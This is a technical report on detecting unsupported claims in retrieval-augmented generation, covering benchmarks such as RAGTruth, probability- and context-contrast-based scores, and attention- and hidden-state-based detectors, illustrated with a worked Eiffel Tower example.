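# Faithfulness monitoring and source attribution from model internals in retrieval-augmented generation

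## What the checks must establish

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a question along with passages fetched from an outside text collection, then writes an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. It paired a retriever, which searched 21 million short chunks of Wikipedia, with a generator, which wrote the answer. Anyone could read, correct or replace the text in the index. The generator's weights held its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever the model can produce without the passages.

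RAG has since spread to nearly every setting in which a language model answers from outside text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of running it. In a pipeline, the designer decides in advance when retrieval happens, while in an agent, the model decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and how often. In both cases, the retrieved passages end up in the prompt, and the model can still write things that no passage contains.

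In an invented example, a visitor asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and whether its lifts are running. The retriever returns an encyclopedia passage that gives 1889 as the opening year (Passage 1) and a notice from the operator that the lifts closed on 3 May for repairs (Passage 2). The model answers: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. Its lifts closed on 3 May. The repairs cost two million euros." The year is in Passage 1, but the model could have produced it without that passage, because so much of its training text mentions it. The closing date is only in Passage 2, and the cost of the repairs is in neither passage.

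### How the model produces the answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question $q$, the passages $c$ and the tokens written so far. The system picks one token, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the steps:

$$P(y \mid q, c) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid q, c, y_{<i})$$

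The last term can contribute to errors because once the answer contains the words "The repairs cost", nearly every fluent continuation is an amount, whether or not a retrieved passage gives one.

How much the passages matter can change from one token to the next. In one version of their system, Lewis and colleagues had the generator predict each token from every passage separately and combined the predictions, so they could compute a weight for how well each passage accounted for each token. When the model wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, the passage that mentioned the novel had the highest weight at the word "Sun". After that the weights evened out, because the generator could finish the title from its own parameters. Current systems usually put all the passages into a single prompt, which doesn't produce these weights, so the same information has to come from the model's output probabilities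 or from inside the network.

That network is a transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as repeated addition. Each token position has a running total, called the residual stream, and every layer adds two vectors to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts this in one line:

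$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state, the total at position $i$ after layer $l$. The attention heads add $a_i^l$ and the feed-forward layer adds $f_i^l$.

An attention head at position $i$ assigns a weight to each position in the text so far, with the weights summing to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the total at $i$. One position can affect another only through attention, so if "3 May" came from Passage 2, some head or chain of heads carried it.

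A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. Ferrando and colleagues report that it is often interpreted as a kind of memory, in which patterns in the hidden state activate stored vectors, which the layer adds to the total. This suggests the hypothesis that attention brings in the passages while the feed-forward layers bring in what the model learned in training. The hypothesis needs testing because the architecture alone does not establish it.

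After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix (the unembedding) to get one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Running the calculation backwards gives the gradient, which measures how much the probability of a chosen output token would change under a tiny change to an input token's vector. The gradient's length gives each input token a sensitivity score, which shows which words in the two passages the probability of the "3" in "3 May" was most sensitive to. Obtaining hidden states, attention weights and gradients requires access to the model's weights, which providers of closed models do not give.

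### Truth, support and use

Someone checking the answer about the tower might want to know whether a claim is true, whether a passage supports it, or whether the model used that passage to write it. Any one of these can hold without the others.

| Claim | Is it true? | Does a passage support it? | Did the model use a passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1889 | Yes | Yes, Passage 1 | The text alone cannot settle it |
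| Lifts closed on 3 May | Yes, if the notice is right | Yes, Passage 2 | Almost certainly, Passage 2 |
| Repairs cost two million euros | Unknown | No | Perhaps: Passage 2 mentions repairs |

Most work on RAG deliberately checks whether the retrieved passages support a claim, not whether the claim is true. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The company's current documents are the authority, and whatever the model memorised about the plan may be out of date. They therefore count a claim that the passages don't support as an error, even if it happens to be true. Conversely, if the operator's notice has the wrong date, the claim about the lifts is false but fully supported.

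Support and use are easy to confuse. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) distinguishes them with two questions: "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?" *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the cited document is among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In the paper's example, a model writes "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a document that agrees. The model may have read the fact there, or it may have written the sentence from memory and then attached a citation that fits. The paper calls the second case post-rationalisation, and *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) still finds it in newer search agents. Because the output is identical in both cases, comparing the answer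 with the document can't distinguish them.

In this report, *support* means that a passage states or implies the claim, and *use* means that the passage causally influenced it. Researchers call both properties "faithfulness", which makes them harder to keep separate. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024) mean support in *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which introduces the sentence-by-sentence monitor SynCheck. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) mean support in one paragraph and influence on the model in another in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which introduces MIRAGE, a method for tracing answers back to passages. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) use "unfaithfulness" to mean answering from parametric memory instead of the passages.

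### How support fails

The sentence about the cost is a baseless error because no passage supports or contradicts it. If the model had written that the lifts closed on 5 May, that would have been a contradicting error. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) calls contradicting errors intrinsic and baseless errors extrinsic. The term "hallucination" commonly covers both.

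A faithfulness check has to count claims that the retrieved passages don't support as well as claims that contradict them. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a metric that penalised only contradictions. The retrieval set-ups scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while a run with no passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict.

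Some claims are neither clearly supported nor clearly wrong, and how to judge them is disputed. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) separates sentences that restate the source from sentences that the source only implies, and accepts a claim weaker than its source but not a stronger one. By that rule, "the lifts closed in early May" passes, but "the lifts closed for the summer" fails. Support can also be spread across several sentences. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the claim is that verified new users of a free trial can get a single seven-day extension. One sentence of the source limits the extension to the free trial, another limits eligibility to new users with verified identity, and a third sets the length. A checker that reads these sentences one at a time finds no support for the claim, even though together they support it.

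### Checking afterwards, checking during

The usual tool for judging support is an entailment checker, or NLI model (for natural language inference), a separate model that takes a passage as premise and a sentence as hypothesis and estimates whether the first implies the second. It should give a high score to Passage 2 paired with "Its lifts closed on 3 May", and a low score to the same passage paired with the sentence about cost. Qi and colleagues note that the computation required grows with the number of sentence-passage pairs, and that the checkers rely on shallow cues in hard cases, do worse in languages with little training data, and miss claims that rest on several documents at once. Even a perfect checker would measure only whether the passage supports the sentence, because it has no access to how the generator produced it.

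The alternative is prompted self-citation, in which the generator is told to add a source marker after each claim. Van Dort and Heuss's prompt, for instance, tells the model to place a bracketed number directly after information from the document, and to answer without one if the document is irrelevant. This needs no second model, but it worked badly for two small models from 2023. On open-ended questions, Qi and colleagues found no valid citation on 54.5% of the sentences from Zephyr 7B and 62.4% of those from Llama 2 7B Chat. A stronger model may well avoid these formatting failures. The more serious problem is that the marker is itself generated text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, van Dort and Heuss found signs that the decision to cite can run in parallel with the production of the answer, driven partly by matching names between the question and the document.

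When to run the check is a separate choice. A check on the finished answer can assess every claim in its full context, but it comes too late to stop an unsupported sentence from shaping the text after it. Wu and colleagues also object to the resources needed to repair answers afterwards. A monitor runs during generation and scores each new token or sentence using the question, the passages and the text so far. The system can then halt, retrieve again or try another continuation. But a monitor has to be fast, and it can't use later text to assess a claim.

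Researchers mostly compare such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen supported one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a monitor gives two unsupported sentences scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three supported sentences scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three supported scores and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the monitor orders five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC measures only ordering, so it doesn't determine what score should trigger an alarm. If unsupported sentences are rare, a monitor with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

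### RAGTruth

Any such figure depends on someone having decided which sentences are bad. Much of this field relies on the human annotations in *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The dataset contains 17,790 responses, one from each of six 2023 models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) to each of 2,965 prompts. The prompts cover three tasks. For question answering, the models answered everyday questions from MS MARCO, a set of web searches, with three passages supplied for each question. For data-to-text writing, they described a restaurant or bar from a structured Yelp record and a few customer reviews. For summarisation, they condensed news articles, some from CNN/Daily Mail and some more recent.

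Two annotators marked the offending spans in each response, and a third review followed where they differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. Each span has one of four types:

- Evident conflict: the source has most of 500 injured people travelling by road, and the response has them airlifted.
- Subtle conflict: a reviewer complains that the restaurant is always crowded, and the response puts it in a crowded area.
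- Evident baseless information: the record lists takeaway, and the response adds delivery.
- Subtle baseless information: a reviewer praises the happy hour, and the response gives it daily hours of 4 to 7 pm.

Baseless spans were much more common than conflicts. Overall, 43.1% of responses contained at least one error. The rate was highest for data-to-text, at 68.6%, compared with 29.1% for question answering. The annotators also tagged 13.5% of the spans as possibly true but not supported by the source. Another 11.5% come from empty fields in the Yelp records that the models read as "no". A detector trained on this data can raise its score just by learning that this reading counts as an error.

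RAGTruth remains the standard benchmark. *CORTEX* (2026) calls it the only public RAG benchmark with human-marked spans fine enough for token-level tests. *LUMINA* (2025) gives the usual split, 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing. RAGTruth's models are now dated and its texts are short. Its question-answering passages average about 1,300 characters, compared with 9,300 for TRIVIA+, the newer benchmark from Chen and colleagues. *LEMON* (2026) adds answers from three newer models, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, but uses a larger Qwen model as the judge, which errs mostly by flagging too much.

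Work on model internals faces a further problem, because the responses came from random sampling and can't be reliably reproduced (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, 2025). Each response is a single sample, and the same model might answer the same prompt without error most of the time.

The biggest worry is the quality of the labels. Yu and colleagues report that re-annotating 408 of the test responses, for a revision called RAGTruth++, raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. A stricter reading may explain part of that increase, but their own review of the wider test set also found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels. When a monitor correctly flags one of the missed spans, it is penalized for a false alarm. Training on the original labels also teaches a monitor to let such spans through.

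## Measuring how much a sentence depends on the retrieved text

Token probabilities take the least extra computation of any signal a monitor can use, because the generator has already computed them. The generator presumably assigns higher probabilities to the tokens of a sentence that the passages support than to those of one they don't.

### Likelihood and entropy

The likelihood of a sentence, like that of a whole answer, shrinks with every extra token, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead and report the perplexity:

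$$\mathrm{PPL}(s) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i \in s} \log P(y_i \mid q, c, y_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of tokens in sentence $s$. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean that it gave the tokens lower probabilities on average.

Averaging can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. If each word is a token, and the model gave "two" in "The repairs cost two million euros" a probability of 0.30 and the other five words 0.90 each, the sentence's perplexity is 1.33. "Its lifts closed on 3 May" has the same perplexity if each of its six words had a probability of 0.75, which can easily happen when there are several natural ways to phrase a sentence. Using the lowest token probability instead of the average would separate these two sentences, but supported sentences also contain unlikely words, such as an unusual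 synonym. When Wu and colleagues tested the minimum on its own across six tasks, its average AUROC was only 0.618 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.622 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

Entropy leaves aside which token the model wrote and measures how spread out the probabilities were at that step:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid q, c, y_{<i}) \log P(v \mid q, c, y_{<i})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Entropy is close to zero after "The repairs cost two", since "million" is almost the only natural continuation, even though no passage gives a figure.

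High probability and low entropy may come from the retrieved passage, but they may equally come from the model's parametric knowledge or from the grammar of the sentence so far. A fluent but false sentence can therefore score well on both measures.

In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) had four models of up to 14 billion parameters answer questions from two Wikipedia-based datasets, HotpotQA and SQuAD. They then prompted for versions of the answers with one unsupported change, such as a different name or date, and matched the original and changed answers by length. Perplexity separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91. However, errors planted on request may not resemble the errors models make unprompted, and on the human-labelled question-answering responses in RAGTruth, the AUROC averaged 0.584.

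They also looked at unprompted errors when the model received only one passage. In two of these tests, the AUROC fell well below chance, to 0.285 (Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA) and 0.200 (Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD), so the unsupported answers mostly looked more confident than the supported ones. The second figure is based on only seven supported answers out of 100. In some cases, the top passage lacked the decisive fact and the model filled it in from memory. In others, the model declined to answer but repeated unsupported names from the question, which are easy to predict. With a second passage, both figures rose to about 0.75.

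In RAG, entropy can also be high when the answer is correct. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, scored each response by its highest token entropy and got AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.67 on the question-answering and summarisation parts of RAGTruth. They trace part of the weakness to attention heads that copy from earlier text. As expected, disabling these heads made correct answers less likely and raised entropy. But the heads also appear to activate neurons in the last layer that flatten the next-token distribution, which pushes entropy back up while the model is copying correctly.

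Confidence also doesn't guarantee that a model is drawing on what it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that models could reliably answer without retrieval and changed the surrounding prompt, for instance by framing it as a child's request for help with a school project. In 10% to 40% of the resulting errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated errors from correct answers.

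In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) list five conditions that an uncertainty score should meet. For example, if the model gives the same answer with and without a document, its uncertainty should fall when the document supports the answer and rise when the document contradicts it. The existing scores they tested satisfied only two of the conditions and violated the other three in most cases. They aim to assess whether the answer is correct, but comparing the model with and without the document can also provide a separate signal.

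### The context contrast

To compute this signal, one runs the model over the same answer twice, once with the passages in the prompt and once without them. The question and the answer so far stay in place both times. At each position this gives two distributions over the next token:

$$P_i(v) = P(v \mid q, c, y_{<i}) \qquad Q_i(v) = P(v \mid q, y_{<i})$$

The difference between them is the context contrast, and there are three common ways to measure it. The simplest is the log-likelihood gap, which looks only at the token the model actually wrote:

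$$\mathrm{gap}_i = \log P_i(y_i) - \log Q_i(y_i)$$

A positive gap means that the passages made the token more likely. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, Q_i) = \sum_v P_i(v) \log \frac{P_i(v)}{Q_i(v)}$$

This is the average gap over all the tokens the model might have written, weighted by their probability with the passages. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the passages change nothing, and it has no upper limit, so a single token that was almost impossible without the passages can dominate the average for a sentence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids this by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, $M_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_i + Q_i)$:

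$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_i, Q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, M_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q_i \,\|\, M_i)$$

It is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

Take the "3" in "Its lifts closed on 3 May", and group the vocabulary into three outcomes: "3", "5" and everything else. With the operator's notice in the prompt, suppose the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Without it the model has little idea of the date, and they are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96. The KL divergence is

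$$0.90 \ln\frac{0.90}{0.02} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.02} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.96} = 3.426 + 0.046 - 0.148 \approx 3.32$$

For "1889", suppose the model gives the right year a probability of 0.97 with the passages and 0.92 without them, leaving 0.03 and 0.08 for everything else. The divergence is about 0.02, because the model predicts the year almost as well without the passages. For "two" in the sentence about the cost, suppose the probability is 0.30 with the passages and 0.28 without them.

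| Token | Probability with passages | Probability without | Gap | KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3" (supported, not remembered) | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.81 | 3.32 | 0.52 |
| "1889" (supported and remembered) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| "two" (unsupported) | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |

When the system picks a wrong token, the gap can fall while the divergences stay the same. Suppose random sampling had picked "5" instead of "3". The gap would fall from 3.81 to 0.92, but the KL divergence at that position would still be 3.32, since it doesn't depend on which token the system picked. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, point out more generally that KL measures how far a context moved the model's answers without showing which answer it moved them toward. In its simplest form, their alternative measures how much the context raised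 or lowered the probability of a target answer, which the user must name.

However, the gap is also an imperfect test of support. The notice makes any date in early May more plausible, so the wrong date has a gap of 0.92, compared with 0.05 for the correct year.

### What a low score leaves open

"1889" and "two" both have a low contrast, although the passages support the year and the cost is invented. The year's contrast is even slightly lower, which makes it look more suspect than the cost. No threshold can fix this, because the contrast measures how much the model's prediction depends on the passages, and the prediction doesn't depend on them for a fact the model learned in training.

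In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) measured the KL divergence between a model's answers with and without a short context, using questions on 122 topics. They expected "Harry hugged Voldemort" to change a model's answer about how friendly the pair are less than "Susie hugged Alia" would for two unfamiliar names. In a Pythia model they examined closely, contexts did change the answers less for entities that appeared more often in the training data. A monitor that relies on this difference alone will therefore tend to raise false alarms on famous people, places and dates.

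Repetition within an answer causes the same problem. Both runs include the text written so far, so if the answer mentions 3 May again two sentences later, the model can copy the date from its own earlier sentence even without the notice. The second mention then has a small gap, although Passage 2 still supports it.

Sorting out the low scores takes some other evidence about support, usually from an entailment checker. Once a claim has failed that check, the run without passages can help with a different question, namely whether the claim might be true anyway. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, estimate the truth of a claim as

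$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{supported})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{supported}) + P(\text{unsupported})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{unsupported})$$

A trained text-alignment model estimates the probability that the retrieved passages support a claim. For long answers, the method estimates the last term, the probability that an unsupported claim is true, by removing the passages and recomputing the probability of the claim's tokens. It therefore rates an unsupported claim as more likely to be true when the model finds the claim likely from memory. Simhi and colleagues found that models can be confident and wrong, which limits how far one can trust this estimate. The estimate also doesn't measure whether the passages support the claim.

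### From whole answers to sentences

The contrast began as a way of scoring complete responses. Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, introduced PMI-Faith for chatbots that answer from a document. For a response $r$, document $d$ and conversation history $h$, the score is

$$\log P(r \mid d, h) - \log P(r \mid h)$$

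Each term is a sum over tokens, so the score is the sum of the token gaps. On BEGIN, a benchmark of 11,059 chatbot responses with human labels, the score reached an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.804 for simple word overlap with the document. The scoring model had only 560 million parameters. BEGIN favours this score, however, because the researchers grouped generic replies with unsupported ones, and a generic reply barely depends on the document.

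ConSens, from Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, uses a ratio of perplexities. If $P_E$ is the perplexity of the answer with an empty context and $P_C$ its perplexity with the passages, then

$$\mathrm{ConSens} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-r}} - 1, \qquad r = \log\frac{P_E}{P_C}$$

The score lies between −1 and 1, and values around or below zero suggest that the passages contributed nothing. Before computing it, the method drops words that appear in the question and words such as "the" and "and", because the passages rarely change their probability much. It then averages the inverse probabilities of the remaining words without taking logarithms first, which gives very unlikely words more weight.

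In the paper's example, the question is what David Baker is known for, and the answer is that he is a biochemist and computational biologist. After filtering, only "biochemist", "computational" and "biologist" count. A context about his work designing proteins lowers the perplexity of "biochemist" from 4,814 to 264, and the answer scores 0.91. The same answer scores −0.94 with a context describing David Baker as an English footballer, and −0.10 with a nonsense sentence as the context.

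Vankov and colleagues tested ConSens with a 1-billion-parameter scoring model. It separated answers written with a Wikipedia extract from answers written without it at an AUROC of 0.92. When they kept the answer the same and removed the two crucial sentences from a biomedical abstract, the AUROC was 0.93, and when they removed one of three retrieved abstracts, it was 0.88. A 70-billion-parameter scorer did no better on any of the three tests and scored only 0.82 on the last, possibly because a larger model has memorized more and so depends less on the text.

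None of these tests includes a mostly sound answer with one invented sentence, which is the case a monitor has to catch. In the answer about the tower, the large gap at "3 May" would raise the average for the whole answer and make the sentence about the cost harder to detect.

### A test at sentence level

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, measured how well the same signal works on individual sentences. The study uses three benchmarks:

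- RAGTruth: a sample of 600 responses, half of them with errors, containing 4,191 sentences.
- TofuEval: 884 summaries of 50 meetings.
- RAGBench: 598 short answers to questions from six domains.

Six open models from four families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, scored the answers. All six were observer models, which process answers generated by a different model so that their own probabilities can be used in place of the generator's.

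Bouke put each source document and all the answers based on it in either the development set or the test set. Answers about the same restaurant share wording and evidence, so a trained detector that had seen some of them could partly recognise the rest. The plain gap needs no training and uses labelled data only to choose an alarm threshold.

Bouke found that, with the 14B scorer, scoring each sentence by its own gap ranked unsupported sentences better than using the average gap of its answer. AUROC was higher by 0.057 on RAGTruth, 0.033 on TofuEval and 0.071 on RAGBench. Sentence scores also helped in judging complete answers. Ranking RAGTruth answers by their lowest sentence gap gave an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.736 for the average gap.

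On RAGTruth sentences, the untrained gap scored 0.717 to 0.745 depending on the scorer, while perplexity scored 0.597 to 0.666. The best result, 0.773, came from a classifier that combined the gap with perplexity, sentence length, JSD and the effects of removing one chunk of the context at a time. That classifier detected baseless and contradicting errors about equally well.

The simplest version of the contrast, the gap, was the best at spotting unsupported sentences, with a score of 0.745. Used alone, the two JSD measures scored 0.65 and 0.61, slightly below the same scorer's perplexity at 0.66. A likely reason, as in the "5 May" example, is that JSD is high wherever the passages change the model's prediction, whether or not the model then writes what they say.

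Bouke compared these scores with five verifiers on the same sentences: an ordinary entailment checker, AlignScore, MiniCheck, ContextCite and an LLM judge. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained specifically to check statements against a text. ContextCite removes random parts of the context and estimates how much each part contributed to a sentence. The LLM judge is a 14B model prompted to assess each sentence. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each method, with the 14B scorer used for the contrast.

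| Method | RAGTruth | RAGBench | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, no training | 0.745 | 0.603 | 0.700 |
| Classifier including the gap | 0.773 | 0.634 | 0.711 |
| Entailment checker, by chunk | 0.721 | 0.636 | 0.727 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.668 | 0.699 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.650 | 0.783 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.647 | 0.788 |
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.714 | 0.881 |

The LLM judge clearly outperformed the classifier on all three benchmarks, MiniCheck did so on RAGTruth and TofuEval, and AlignScore did so only on TofuEval. On RAGTruth, adding the contrast measures to the weaker verifiers raised their AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, but adding them did not improve the judge, or MiniCheck when it read the whole context. A system that can run the judge or MiniCheck on the whole context therefore gains little from adding the contrast measures.

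RAGBench was hard for every method, and the untrained gap did worst there. Bouke's explanation is that a scorer can often answer short factual questions from memory, so removing the passage changes little, as in the "1889" example. The question-answering format doesn't seem to be the cause, because the classifier reached 0.800 on RAGTruth's question-answering responses. But RAGBench also has the longest contexts, and the limits of 1,800 tokens for context and 256 for answers truncated 23.4% of its cases. The study didn't separate the effect of truncation from that of the scorer's memory.

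Removing passages also shortens the prompt and shifts the text after them, which can change probabilities for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Bouke therefore treats the probability gap as a sign of dependence and recommends using it to decide which sentences a person should review first.

### What it costs

The main argument for the contrast is that it can take little computation. With the 1.5B scorer, the gap took about 429 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, roughly one forty-seventh of the LLM judge's 20,376 billion. That configuration scored 0.717. The classifier that scored 0.773 used the 14B scorer and took 17,897 billion operations, nearly as many as the judge. MiniCheck, reading the full context, scored higher than both, at 0.831, with 717 billion operations. However, MiniCheck requires a separate model and labelled examples to train it, and the gap requires neither.

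Compute can be measured more generally in forward passes, meaning runs of text through the network. Likelihood and entropy need no extra pass during generation, because the generator already computes the probabilities. The context contrast needs one extra pass, without the passages. For a finished answer, each pass can score all the tokens at once, so an observer model needs two passes however long the answer is. Removing each of $K$ chunks in turn, which also points to a candidate source for each sentence, brings the total to $K + 2$, or seven with the five chunks Bouke used.

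During generation, the run without passages has to advance token by token with the main run. Wu and colleagues, whose SynCheck monitor includes the KL divergence among its signals, note that the two can run in parallel at each token. With enough spare hardware, the second run need not add much delay, though it still takes extra computation. Its prompt is shorter than the main run's. A sentence's score uses no later text, so it is ready as soon as the sentence's last token is.

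The gap requires only two probabilities per token, while KL and JSD require both full distributions over the vocabulary. If the provider of a closed model doesn't release these probabilities, an observer model can compute its own, as in Bouke's study. The score then measures how much the observer's predictions depend on the passages. This can differ from the generator's dependence, because one model may have a fact stored in its weights that the other can get only from the passages.

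## Reading attention, feed-forward layers and hidden states

The context contrast can't separate "1889", which Passage 1 supports, from the invented "two", but signals from inside the network might. If the model used Passage 1 when it generated "1889", some attention head should have attended to that passage. Since 2024, researchers have built detectors that use attention weights, feed-forward layers and hidden states.

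### Attention on the passages

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the hypothesis that a model making something up attends less to the context and more to its own recent words. At each step, they take every attention head in turn and compute its average weight on a context token, $\bar{a}_{\text{ctx}}$, and its average weight on an answer token written so far, $\bar{a}_{\text{ans}}$. The head's lookback ratio is

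$$r = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{ctx}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{ctx}} + \bar{a}_{\text{ans}}}$$

Because these are averages per token, the ratio differs from the share of attention that the context receives. If a head puts 60% of its attention on 200 context tokens and 40% on ten answer tokens, the averages are 0.003 and 0.04, and the ratio is only 0.07. The ratio also changes as the answer grows. At the first answer token there are no earlier answer tokens to average over, and *LEMON*, which uses the same ratios two years later, sets that average to zero.

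Llama 2 7B Chat has 1,024 attention heads, so each token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a span of text and fit a logistic regression with one weight per head. The training data came from the same model's answers to 2,655 questions and its summaries of 1,000 news articles. GPT-4o labeled the unsupported spans, and its labels matched human judgment on 97% of the 70 examples checked.

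When the detector had the exact boundaries of each span, training on question answering gave an AUROC of 0.912 on held-out questions and 0.853 on summaries. A running system doesn't know where an unsupported span begins or ends, and on fixed windows of eight tokens the scores fell to 0.871 and 0.661. A classifier trained on the hidden state at layer 28 scored much higher on the task it was trained on, at 0.973, but lower on the other, at 0.577. Performance drops less with the ratios when the task changes, probably because they contain little information about topic or wording, but an AUROC of 0.661 is still weak.

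Training also cannot make attention ratios distinguish between candidate tokens at the same step, because the model computes its attention before it picks one. If the system samples "5" instead of "3" in "Its lifts closed on 3 May", the ratios at that position are identical, and only the ratios at later tokens can differ.

### Attention against feed-forward layers

A low lookback ratio doesn't show what the model relied on instead of the passages. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) adds a second measurement, based on the hypothesis that feed-forward layers supply what the model learned in training.

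Their external context score asks whether the token being written resembles the text a head is attending to. For each head, they take the 10% of context tokens with the highest attention weights and average those tokens' last-layer hidden states into a vector $e$. The score is the cosine similarity between $e$ and the current token's last-layer state $x_n^L$:

$$\mathcal{E}_n^{l,h} = \frac{e \cdot x_n^L}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert x_n^L\rVert}$$

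The parametric knowledge score uses a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate hidden state, as if the network ended there. This gives a next-token distribution $q$ at any depth. Sun and colleagues compute it just before and just after each feed-forward layer and measure the change:

$$\mathcal{P}_n^{l} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q(x_n^{\mathrm{mid},l}),\; q(x_n^{l})\big)$$

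A regression then combines the scores from a chosen set of heads $\mathcal{A}$ and late feed-forward layers $\mathcal{F}$:

$$\mathcal{H}_n = \sum_{l \in \mathcal{F}} \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_n^{l} - \sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal{A}} \beta\,\mathcal{E}_n^{l,h}$$

If the hypothesis is right, "3" should get a low suspicion score, because some heads attend to the date in Passage 2 and the feed-forward layers add little. At "two", the heads may attend to the word "repairs", which is a poor match for a number, while the late layers raise the probability of some plausible amount.

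An answer's score is the average of its token scores. A second version splits the passages and the answer into chunks, pairs each answer chunk with the passage chunk it attends to most, and compares the two with a separate embedding model. On the RAGTruth responses of Llama 2 7B, the token version had an AUROC of 0.733 and the chunk version 0.746. For Llama 3 8B, the token version scored higher, at 0.752 against 0.729. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) keeps the two-sided design but replaces both scores with trained probes that estimate semantic entropy, which is how much the model's answers would vary in meaning if it were sampled repeatedly.

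*LUMINA* raises two objections to ReDeEP. The first is that ReDeEP requires choosing the heads and layers again for each model and dataset. The second is that Sun and colleagues showed that ReDeEP's scores correlate with errors, but not that they measure the model's use of the passages or of its memory.

LUMINA avoids the choice of heads by measuring the context side from the output. It runs the model a second time with random documents in place of the retrieved ones and compares the two next-token distributions, $P$ and $Q$, by their maximum mean discrepancy. With the kernel the paper uses, the formula simplifies to

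$$\mathcal{E}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Big\lVert \sum_v \big(P(v) - Q(v)\big)\,\hat{e}_v \Big\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{e}_v$ is the embedding of token $v$ scaled to length one. Unlike the KL divergence, this takes account of meaning, so a shift of probability from "closed" to "shut" counts for little. The same property could be a drawback for dates and amounts if the embeddings of different digits are close together.

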